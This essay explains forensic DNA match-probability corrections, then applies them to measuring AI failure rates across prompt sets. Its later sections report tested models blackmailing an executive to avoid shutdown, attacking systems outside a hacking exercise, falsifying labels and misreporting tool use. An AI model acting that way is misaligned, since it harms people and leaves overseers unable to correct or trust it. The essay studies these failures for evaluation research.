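The 1996 committee used θ in two of its recommendations, and they answer different questions.

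Recommendation 4.1 covers the ordinary case, in which nobody knows the subgroup of the person who left the DNA. The analyst needs the profile's frequency in the broad population, and so uses the formula above for homozygotes. The committee left the heterozygote formula at 2pq because correcting it would usually make the evidence look stronger.

The homozygote formula applies only if the laboratory can read the exact genotype. In the early 1990s, many laboratories used a method that could miss a person's second allele, so that a heterozygote looked like a homozygote. For this method, the committee recommended replacing p² with 2p. People with at least one copy of an allele can never make up more than 2p of the population, so 2p is an upper limit even if the laboratory has missed an allele.

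Recommendation 4.2 applies when the source of the DNA is known to belong to a particular subgroup, for example when the suspect and all the other possible sources live in one isolated village. The analyst uses the subgroup's own database if there is one. Otherwise, the analyst takes the allele frequencies of the broad population and applies formulas by Balding and Nichols, the two geneticists who wanted courts to assume a shared subgroup in every case.

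These formulas give the probability that a second member of the subgroup has a profile, given that one member has it. As in the two-village example, the first observation gives evidence about which subgroup is involved. In the population of two groups, if the subgroup has a 90% chance of being Group I, the first allele has a 54% chance of being A. If it is A, Group II becomes more likely, and the chance that a second allele from the same group is also A rises to 0.306 ÷ 0.54, or 56.7%.

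The expression θ + (1−θ)p gives the same number. Geneticists often explain this expression by ancestry. With probability θ, the two alleles are copies of a single allele in a shared ancestor, so the second is certain to match the first. Otherwise, the second allele is an independent draw, with probability p of being A.

Each further copy of the allele raises the probability again. *DNA identification by pedigree likelihood ratio accommodating population substructure and mutations* gives the general rule, as that paper states it. After an analyst has seen n alleles from the subgroup, of which x were A, the probability that the next one is A is

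[xθ + (1−θ)p] ÷ [1 + (n−1)θ]

Suppose that the trace is AA, that A has a frequency of 0.1 in the broad population, and that θ is 0.03. The analyst has seen two alleles, both A, so the chance that another person's first allele is A is 15.2%. If it is, the analyst has now seen three A alleles out of three, and the chance that the person's second allele is also A is 17.6%. Multiplying the two chances gives a match probability of 2.7%. For a heterozygous trace, the analyst has seen each allele once, and doubles the product because the other person could have inherited the two alleles in either order.

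In symbols, these steps are the Balding–Nichols formulas. The examples in the table use allele frequencies of p = 0.1 for A and q = 0.2 for B, with θ = 0.03.

| | Recommendation 4.1 | Recommendation 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the DNA | Subgroup unknown | Known subgroup without its own data |
| AA homozygote | p² + p(1−p)θ | [2θ + (1−θ)p][3θ + (1−θ)p] ÷ [(1+θ)(1+2θ)] |
| AB heterozygote | 2pq | 2[θ + (1−θ)p][θ + (1−θ)q] ÷ [(1+θ)(1+2θ)] |
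| Example: AA | 1 in 79 | 1 in 37 |
| Example: AB | 1 in 25 | 1 in 19 |

Without correction, the match probability for AA would be 1 in 100. Recommendation 4.1 changes this figure only a little because it accounts only for the resemblance between one person's two alleles. Recommendation 4.2 also accounts for the resemblance between that person and the source of the trace.

The Balding–Nichols formulas need one more assumption than the Wahlund effect. The variance between subgroups is enough to determine the probability of a second copy of an allele, but the probabilities of a third and fourth copy depend on the whole distribution of allele frequencies across subgroups. Geneticists therefore have to choose a model for that distribution. The 1996 committee found that formulas from different models agree closely if θ is below about 0.02.

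American laboratories mostly use Recommendation 4.1. *The factor of 10 in forensic DNA match probabilities* (Gittelson, Moretti and colleagues, 2017) points out that this recommendation gives the probability of seeing a profile once, whereas the weight of a match depends on the probability of seeing it again. The two probabilities are equal only if seeing the profile in one person carries no information about whether the next person has it. The 1996 committee considered that a reasonable assumption for most cases, but most of the software that laboratories use to interpret complex samples follows Recommendation 4.2 or something similar.

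### What θ does to a four-locus profile

In the National Research Council committee's four-locus example, a shared subgroup lowered the likelihood ratio from 379 million to 120 million. The profile is heterozygous at every locus, and the allele frequencies come from the database for white Americans. The table breaks these totals down by locus to show how the correction accumulates across loci. The θ columns use the formulas of Recommendation 4.2.

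| Locus | Allele frequencies | Likelihood ratio, product rule | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.03 | Interim ceiling principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2S44 | 0.035 and 0.083 | 172 | 125 | 77 | 40 |
| D1S7 | 0.029 and 0.068 | 254 | 172 | 98 | 50 |
| D4S139 | 0.072 and 0.131 | 53 | 45 | 35 | 27 |
| D10S28 | 0.047 and 0.065 | 164 | 123 | 78 | 50 |
| All four | | 379 million | 120 million | 20.4 million | 2.68 million |

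A θ of 0.03 lowers the likelihood ratio modestly at each locus, from 254 to 98 at D1S7, which has the rarest alleles, and from 53 to 35 at D4S139, which has the most common ones. These reductions multiply, so over four loci they make the evidence about 19 times weaker. The interim ceiling principle makes it about 140 times weaker. Seven of the eight alleles have frequencies below 10% among white Americans, and the principle raises these to at least 10%, which discards most of the information in the alleles' rarity.

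The correction lowers the likelihood ratio more when a locus is homozygous. If the profile had two copies of the 0.035 allele at D2S44, the product rule would give a likelihood ratio of 1.8 billion for the four loci. This would fall to 280 million with θ = 0.01 and to 24.8 million with θ = 0.03, which is more than 70 times smaller.

Modern profiles have many more loci, so the correction can be huge without affecting the conclusion. *Population Genetic Data for 23 STR Loci of the Maya Chortí*, a study of an indigenous people in Honduras, gives an average match probability of about 1 in 85 sextillion without a correction. With θ = 0.03, it is about 1 in 4 quintillion. That is about 20,000 times higher, but still far smaller than 1 divided by the number of people who have ever lived.

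### Where the values of θ come from

Geneticists estimate θ by comparing allele frequencies between subgroups, or by counting how many more homozygotes a population has than the Hardy–Weinberg proportions predict. The 1996 committee cited estimates of 0.002 for white Americans, 0.007 for Black Americans and 0.009 for Hispanic Americans. It recommended 0.01 for the US population as a whole, slightly above the highest of the three.

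For small, isolated populations, the committee recommended 0.03, a number it reached by considering marriages between cousins. The value would be 1/16, or about 0.06, if everyone's parents were first cousins, and 1/64, or about 0.016, if they were second cousins. The committee took a value between the two as a reasonable upper limit.

The UK's Forensic Science Regulator recommends 0.03 for routine use, and up to 0.05 for small, isolated populations that may differ greatly from the available databases. An earlier analysis had supported 0.02. Later estimates showed that 0.02 was nearly always cautious enough, but not for some comparisons, such as Latin Americans with the white database. The British default is three times the American one, partly because it must also protect the defendant if the true source comes from a different population group.

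An estimate of θ also depends on the population the subgroup is compared with. Steele, Syndercombe Court and Balding (2014), in *Worldwide Estimates Relative to Five Continental-Scale Populations*, estimated θ relative to a hypothetical ancestral population, which is the usual method in population genetics, and relative to a sampled population. They consider the second more appropriate for forensic work, where the analyst takes allele frequencies from a database of living people. Their estimates were low overall when they compared each subgroup with the most suitable of the five populations.

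This helps explain why some published values look alarming. Jobling cites a worldwide figure of 4.5% for 13 loci in the American forensic system, well above the committee's 1% and 3%. That figure measures how much indigenous peoples differ across the world, but an American analyst needs to know how much a subgroup differs from the database chosen for it.

A better reason to worry about low estimates is that they may reflect how researchers collected the data. Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *Human Neutral Genetic Variation and Forensic STR Data*, analysed forensic data from 141 populations and found about half as much differentiation between populations as another estimate had suggested. However much data they have, analysts also cannot determine the exact θ for a case without knowing which subgroup is relevant. *Assessing the Forensic Value of DNA Evidence from Y Chromosomes and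 Mitogenomes* notes that this subgroup is usually not well defined. Analysts only assume that it includes the suspect and at least some of the other possible sources.

For this reason, a laboratory's θ is partly a policy choice. *Population Genetic Data for 23 STR Loci of the Pech Ethnic Group*, a study of another indigenous people in Honduras, reports that forensic laboratories there use 0.01 for everyone and proposes separate values for different populations. The Chortí study would keep 0.01 as the default for people who identify as Chortí and use 0.03 only when the evidence is especially important or there are signs that a village is isolated. Following the National Research Council committee's advice on small, isolated populations would mean using 0.03 more often.

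### Whether the correction is cautious enough

The 1996 committee tested the Balding–Nichols formulas by using a deliberately wrong database, an equal mixture of white and Black Americans, to estimate the frequencies of profiles among white people alone. The ordinary product rule underestimated the frequencies of many of the more common profiles, although no estimate was wrong by more than a factor of 15. With the Balding–Nichols formulas and a θ of 0.01, most estimates favoured the defendant. The exceptions were again the more common profiles, because adding a small θ to a large allele frequency changes it very little.

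The Forensic Science Regulator's simulation addressed the second purpose of the British value. In it, a θ of 0.03 was cautious for over 99.9% of single-source profiles. The simulated profiles came from the same broad databases that supplied the allele frequencies, so the result strongly supports the choice of database but is weaker evidence for cases where the suspect and the culprit share a small subgroup that none of the databases represents well.

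Gittelson and colleagues studied subgroups directly, using databases from many populations within four broad groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Hispanic. Their first experiment re-examined a rule of thumb that analysts had been repeating in court for twenty years. The 1996 committee had concluded that using a broad racial database instead of a subgroup's own would probably change a profile's frequency by no more than a factor of about 10 in either direction.

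The researchers simulated profiles from one population's allele frequencies. They then calculated each profile's frequency twice under Recommendation 4.1, once with that population's database and once with another from the same broad group. More than 90% of the pairs of results agreed within a factor of 10 with four loci, but only about half did with 15. When the second database was one of the general American ones that laboratories use, the share was between 60% and 80%. Most of the larger errors made the profile look too rare, which overstates the evidence against a defendant.

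Some of this was sampling error. When Gittelson and colleagues created several databases of 100 people from a single population, about 11% of the 15-locus comparisons still differed by more than a factor of 10. That was too few to explain the main result, so they attributed the rest to real differences between subgroups. The old rule of thumb failed mainly because small differences at each locus multiply, and modern profiles have more loci.

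Their second experiment tested Recommendation 4.2 with a θ of 0.01. For each broad group, they simulated 10,000 profiles at each of four profile lengths. They compared the corrected match probability from a general American database with the uncorrected one from the subgroup's own database. For 15 loci, the corrected figure was more cautious in over 95% of cases with most of the general databases. The share was a little over 93% for one Asian database and a little over 85% for a database of Hispanic people from the south-western United States. Even there, the corrected figure made a match look more than 10 times too rare in only slightly over 1% of cases.

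Gittelson and colleagues describe this as a "large conservative bias". At the extreme, the corrected match probability was 100 million times the one calculated from the subgroup's own data. Because both experiments used a θ of 0.01, together they suggest that the choice between the recommendations matters more than the exact value of θ. Recommendation 4.2 adds θ to every allele at every locus, so its margin of safety grows with the number of loci in the profile. Recommendation 4.1 changes only the homozygous loci, which are a minority in most profiles.

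The researchers did not have enough real profiles from each subgroup, so in both experiments they built artificial ones by drawing the alleles at each locus independently. They also compared their results with a product-rule calculation rather than a count of real matches. The simulations therefore could not have detected whether a match at some loci makes a match at the others more likely in real people.

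More recent work suggests that this does happen. *Population Genetic Issues for Forensic DNA Profiles* (Weir, Buckleton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study in which Aalbers and Weir compared match probabilities with the matches found in real data. The calculations became less cautious as the number of markers grew, and more so for newer methods that read the DNA sequence of each allele than for methods that measure only its length. Aalbers and Weir concluded that θ can compensate for dependence between loci, although θ comes from differences in allele frequency at a single locus. They also warned against combining markers from different systems, because they found dependence even between loci that are not physically linked.

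Laboratories that adopt sequencing will need new estimates of θ because sequencing distinguishes alleles of the same length. Weir and colleagues report that another team has produced such estimates for five broad populations, using 7,005 samples from 39 datasets.

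## Which prompts or tasks a failure rate is measured on

The θ correction adjusts a match probability after someone has chosen the population. For AI models, the equivalent choice of prompts is still unsettled, and it depends on what people will do with a model the public hasn't used yet. Testers rely on five kinds of prompt collection, and a failure rate means something different on each.

| Prompts or tasks | Question | Who can obtain them |
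|---|---|---|
| Recent real traffic | How often will the model fail if people use it as they used the last one? | The developer |
| Prompts that made earlier models fail | Does the new model still fail where the old ones did? | Mostly the developer |
| Public conversation sets | How often would it fail with the people who agreed to share their chats? | Anyone |
| Fixed standard sets | How does it compare with other models on the same test? | Anyone for practice prompts, the organiser for hidden ones |
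| Constructed scenarios | What does it do in a situation that the tester invented? | Anyone who can run the model |

Readers often cannot tell how much access the testers had. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, and 13 gave no information about the access and resources behind the tests.

### An earlier answer from software engineering

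Software engineers faced this choice long before chatbots. In a 1993 article, *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described a solution called an operational profile, which lists the operations a system performs and the probability of each. A hypothetical telephone exchange might have a profile of 90% ordinary calls, 9% forwarded calls and 1% conference calls. Testers choose test cases at random with these probabilities, so the failure rate in testing estimates the rate customers will experience.

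These probabilities are the weights in the sum that gives an AI failure rate. Musa expected different types of customer to have different profiles, so one piece of software can have several correct failure rates. Musa also wanted extra tests for rare but critical operations.

A language model is harder to profile than a telephone exchange. The exchange's designers know its operations because they built each one, but a chatbot accepts any text, so nobody can list all its operations. Two prompts that look like the same operation may also have very different failure rates. A developer can get around this by randomly sampling what users typed. Common requests then appear in the sample more often than rare ones, without anyone having to define or count the types of request.

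### Standard sets and hard prompts

A fixed standard set of prompts makes results comparable but isn't designed to match real use. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by a working group at MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. Version 1.0 covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and unsafe medical or financial advice. Each test is one prompt and one response. Several specialised models label the responses, people check a small share of the labels, and the system receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

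This prompt set can appeal to an auditor and a developer who distrust each other's prompts, because neither of them chose it. The working group was open to anyone and decided by consensus which hazards to cover. It also keeps some prompts hidden, so a developer cannot simply train a model to pass. But every prompt in the set is an attempt to get a bad response, and the set doesn't show how often users make such attempts. Version 1.0 also leaves out harm that builds up over a long conversation.

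Fixed sets also become less useful as models improve. In its GPT-5 system card (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI wrote that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard set, so the set was no longer informative. The company moved to a harder set, built from real conversations with its released products and focused on cases that its existing models handled badly.

Testers can find failures efficiently with hard prompts. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content on 21% of the hard prompts for that category, so 1,000 of them would give testers about 210 failures to study. A random sample of 1,000 production replies would contain fewer than one such failure on average.

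As with any hand-picked prompts, though, the rate describes only the selection. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company warns that error rates on these prompts are not representative of average production traffic. Williams and colleagues later published both rates for the same model:

| Type of harmful content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 production replies | Hard-prompt rate ÷ production rate |
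|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratio varies about twentyfold among the first four rows, and in the last row the hard prompts produced no failures at all, so one can't recover the production rate by dividing the hard-prompt rate by a fixed ratio. The order also changes, with sexual content the most common of these failures in production but well behind harassment and violence on the hard prompts.

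Small shifts in how people use a category can also change these scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate on hard hate prompts rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. The company traced the higher rate to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation.

Hard prompts also favour the newest model. A prompt enters the set because an older model failed on it, so a new model that fails on different prompts will look better than its predecessors even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two earlier models did worse than Astra on a set of attack prompts, which OpenAI says is expected because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models.

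### Constructed scenarios and the dispute over blackmail

Some testers invent a situation in which the model has a reason to misbehave, and count how often it does. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

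People disagreed about what such numbers show. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticised research on AI "scheming" by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the earlier researchers had relied too much on anecdotes and been too quick to see human traits. A natural objection to the blackmail scenario is that its writers placed a motive, a secret and a deadline side by side and removed the milder options. The 96% would then partly measure how well they wrote the scenario.

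The Anthropic researchers had conceded much of this. They described the scenarios as artificial, said they had deliberately restricted the model's options, and knew of no such case in real use. They wanted to learn whether models would do this at all before companies gave them more autonomy.

Much of the dispute disappears once the failure rate is split into its parts. The scenario measures r, the failure rate within one very narrow prompt group, but leaves w, the group's share of real use, unknown. If one conversation in 10 million resembled the scenario, a 96% failure rate would mean about 96 blackmail attempts per billion conversations. If no real conversation resembled it, there would be none. The critics are right that the 96% figure alone can't predict how often blackmail would happen in real use. But when r is that high, users are safe only if w is tiny, and w depends on what customers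 do with the model.

Results from later scenarios confirm that r can depend on a sentence or two in the prompt. In tests reported in the Astra system card, the AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The card also reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of another scenario, but in none of 20,000 when the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. Goals written into the instructions also affect r, as Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported for an earlier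 model.

This sensitivity makes a single rate hard to interpret, but it is also the best reason to construct scenarios. Testers can change one sentence, keep everything else the same and see what triggers the behaviour, which ordinary traffic rarely allows. They can also test situations that haven't happened yet, or recreate one that has. OpenAI's models misbehaved in 2026 in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident, which centred on very difficult problems from a hacking benchmark. The company then built a test from such problems and added decoy systems that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

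OpenAI cautions that Astra's failure rate of zero does not show that the model would respect every boundary in the real world, because the test covered only two planted services during unusually hard tasks. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. A failure in a constructed scenario proves that the behaviour is possible, but it is hard to generalise from a scenario in which the model didn't fail.

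### Replaying real traffic

Deployment simulation uses situations that have already occurred. Williams and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up that resembles the real product.
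3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count the failures. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour in the model's last reply. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine concern misconduct, such as inventing the results of a web search. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

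The main argument for this method is that it measures the failures users will actually meet, and that anyone with the data can check the forecast later. It also depends less on the testers' imagination. GPT-5.1, for example, used its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Few people would think of writing a test for that, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that an automated search of the replayed conversations would have caught it before release. The paper also points out that testers can widen the coverage by replaying more conversations, which takes more computing power but no more hand-written prompts. The method still misses behaviour too rare to appear in the sample.

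### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first asked whether each method could predict if a failure would become more or less common. Hard prompts exist for only nine of the harmful-content categories. In these categories, the production rate changed at least 1.5-fold 13 times over three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly (92%), while the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%), little better than chance.

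Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts, so the prompts predicted no direction of change. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. When smaller changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

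The researchers also compared the size of the predicted and actual rates. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. A high correlation was easier to achieve because production rates ranged from below 1 to over 300 per 100,000 replies, so a forecaster who knew only which failures are common and which are rare would already score well.

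As a tougher baseline, the researchers assumed that nothing would change and used each category's rate under GPT-5.2 as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so there is no evidence that the simulation is better). The table shows five of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
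|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. However, it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half when they rose, and its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. The scoring rule penalises errors most heavily in the common categories, so the error on fabricated facts had a large effect on the score. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast on average.

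The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably emphasise the large changes, because a developer needs to know about those before a release. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, so they still have to decide whether to believe the simulation when it predicts a large change.

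OpenAI published forecasts when it released GPT-5.4. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not violate its harassment policy, which is 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. It expected a lower rate in production because the product has other safeguards. Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 per 100,000, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.4, a modest error.

### Changed traffic or a poor replica

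A forecast can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay differs from the live product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations.

If that replay gives a different failure rate from production, the replay set-up must be the cause, because the model and the traffic are the same. Comparing that replay with the one on GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of changed traffic, because both replays use the same model and set-up.

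In a hypothetical example, a failure has a rate of 10 per 100,000 when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, 20 when it replays its own, and 15 in production. The change in traffic made the forecast of 10 too low by a factor of 2, while the replay set-up made it too high by a factor of 1.33. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the set-up. If the set-up had replicated the live product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, and have since corrected this. A few weeks after the GPT-5.4 outcomes came in, OpenAI still described the method as experimental in the GPT-5.5 system card, with "significant biases" in some estimates.

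The larger problem was an engineering one, which is good news for developers. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, released a few months apart. Nobody has shown that traffic error stays small when a model gains an ability that changes what people use it for, and Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that it does.

Traffic also changes while the model stays the same. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this. Even so, "recent real traffic" is too vague for an auditor and a developer to agree on, since samples from different months can give different rates.

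### What the sample left out

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and data from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which other companies use to build the models into their own products) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons, they also excluded any conversation with a file attached.

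These gaps hardly affect the comparison between forecasting methods, because the forecasts and the outcomes describe the same slice of traffic. But the rates themselves may not hold for OpenAI's models in general. The figure of 110 per 100,000 for sexual content could be too high, because businesses probably make fewer such requests than the public, or too low, because people with something to hide have reason to choose a Temporary Chat or withhold their data. Hostile prompts can cause most of the failures even when they are a tiny share of traffic, so losing even a few of the users who send them could make a model look much safer than it is.

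The exclusions also limit the finding that calculator hacking was the only new kind of misconduct. The sample contained no files, so it could not show whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in an attached document. It also excluded the API and Codex, so it contained little of the work in which a model can delete data or leak a password.

Williams and colleagues separately studied coding agents, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. Replaying these tasks is harder because an agent may call hundreds of tools, and an untested model could do real damage on a live system. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked a judge model to pick the real continuation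 from a pair in which the other was simulated. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing Astra in September 2026. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, it counted 34 serious failures by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure counted as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI treats the counts as evidence about use by its own staff, not as a direct measure of safety for customers. The counts cover only one group of coders, who work at an AI company and have little reason to attack its systems.

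### Public conversations as a substitute

An auditor without a developer's logs can replay public conversations instead. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million of them in the WildChat dataset by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts of failure rates in production were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

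That is a respectable result for conversations that were two to three years old. With public data, unlike private logs, anyone can also repeat the test and run it on models from competing developers, who will not show one another their users' conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where WildChat falls short. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Prediction errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all the misconduct categories was a factor of 3.6. But the agent-related categories matter more as models do more work on their own.

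Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and graders use it to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Removing this reasoning raised the average error for misconduct only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty.

The auditor also depends on the developer to find out how accurate the forecasts are. OpenAI had to compare WildChat's forecasts with private data to show that they were usable for its models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether it works as well for other companies' models. An auditor who used it on another company's model would have no error estimate until that company made the same comparison.

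Sheahan and Carroll also tested other companies' models on WildChat, but only to rank them. They replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. They compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. As an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 may be lenient towards other OpenAI models. Using a different OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the order, but that judge may be lenient in the same way.

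Models rank almost identically on everyday chats and on scenarios designed to provoke sabotage, which is surprising. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Models that behave badly in ordinary conversations may also be more prone to serious misconduct, in which case cheap public data can serve as a warning. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as complying too readily or making things up, and measure serious misconduct less than its scenarios suggest. To find out, someone would have to compare the rankings separately for each type of failure, because an overall score does not show which failures produced it.

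## Variation between groups of prompts

An overall failure rate, like an overall score, can hide differences between groups of prompts. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every kind of prompt carries the same small risk, or that one kind is dangerous and the rest are safe. The formula for θ can distinguish these cases if prompt groups replace population subgroups and failure rates replace allele frequencies.

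### From θ to ρ

With w and r again standing for each group's weight and failure rate, and p for the overall failure rate, the variance of the failure rate between groups is

variance = (w₁r₁² + w₂r₂² + …) − p²

As with alleles, the variance can be at most p(1−p). The between-group correlation, ρ, is the actual variance as a fraction of this maximum:

ρ = variance ÷ [p(1−p)]

To see what ρ means in practice, pick a prompt group at random, with each group's chance equal to its weight, and run two prompts from it. In a group with failure rate r, both fail with probability r². Averaged over the groups, this is the part in brackets above, which equals p² + ρp(1−p). Dividing by p, the chance that the first prompt fails, gives

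chance of another failure in the same group = ρ + (1−ρ)p

This is the expression that geneticists use for a second copy of an allele.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on 1% of its traffic and never on the rest. Then p is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The variance is 0.01 × 0.01² − 0.0001², which is 0.00000099, and ρ is about 0.01. If testers see the model fail on one prompt, the expected failure rate in that prompt's group rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

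The overall rate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with any value of ρ from 0 to 1:

| Share of traffic where the model can fail | Failure rate there | ρ | Chance of another failure in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% | about 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1 | 100% |

### Why values of θ do not carry over

Forensic laboratories usually set θ to 0.01 or 0.03. If a tester borrowed one of these values as a safety margin, it would raise the expected frequency of a rare failure by a much larger factor than that of a common allele. With θ = 0.01, seeing an allele with a frequency of 0.1 raises its expected frequency in the subgroup to 0.109, while seeing a failure with a frequency of 0.0001 raises its expected frequency to about 0.0101, roughly 100 times the original value.

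The values also depend on facts about people. The National Research Council committee could call 0.01 cautious because human subgroups differ so little at the loci that laboratories use. At the main loci of the early 1990s, 98.6% of the genetic diversity was between individuals in the same subgroup, and only 0.6% was between subgroups of the same race. Groups that share recent ancestors start out similar, and marriage between them reduces the remaining differences. The loci also have no known function, so natural selection is unlikely to make the groups differ. The committee noted that genes under selection, such as those for resistance to malaria, can differ much more between populations.

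No comparable process mixes groups of prompts, so a model's failure rates on poetry and on hacking need not be close. Prompts also undergo something like selection, since attackers look for the ones that work and developers train their models on the ones they know about.

The value of ρ also depends heavily on how testers draw the groups. The hypothetical model with a failure rate of 8 per 100,000 under the mild mix has a ρ of about 0.03 across its three groups: ordinary chat, coding with credentials and hostile prompts. This matches the committee's θ for isolated populations, but only by coincidence. Suppose the model fails on 1 in 20 hostile prompts because 5% of them use a single template that always makes it fail, while the others never do. Making that template its own group raises ρ to 0.63 without changing the model, the traffic or the overall failure rate. Dividing groups more finely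 can never lower ρ. Geneticists also get different values of θ from different subgroups, but no plausible division of Americans by ancestry would raise θ this much.

The Balding–Nichols formulas are equivalent to assuming that an allele's frequency varies between subgroups according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The choice of distribution hardly matters for DNA, where θ is small, but it can matter a great deal for rare failures. In the example above, all failures come from a group with a failure rate of 1%, so the expected rate after two failures is still 1%. Under a beta distribution with the same p and ρ, it would be about 2%. Testers who want to predict more than the next failure therefore need to know how the group rates are distributed, as well as ρ.

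### Measuring ρ

If testers know which group each prompt belongs to, they can run many prompts from every group and compare the failure rates, allowing for differences due to chance. When failures are rare, this wastes most of the effort on groups that produce no failures.

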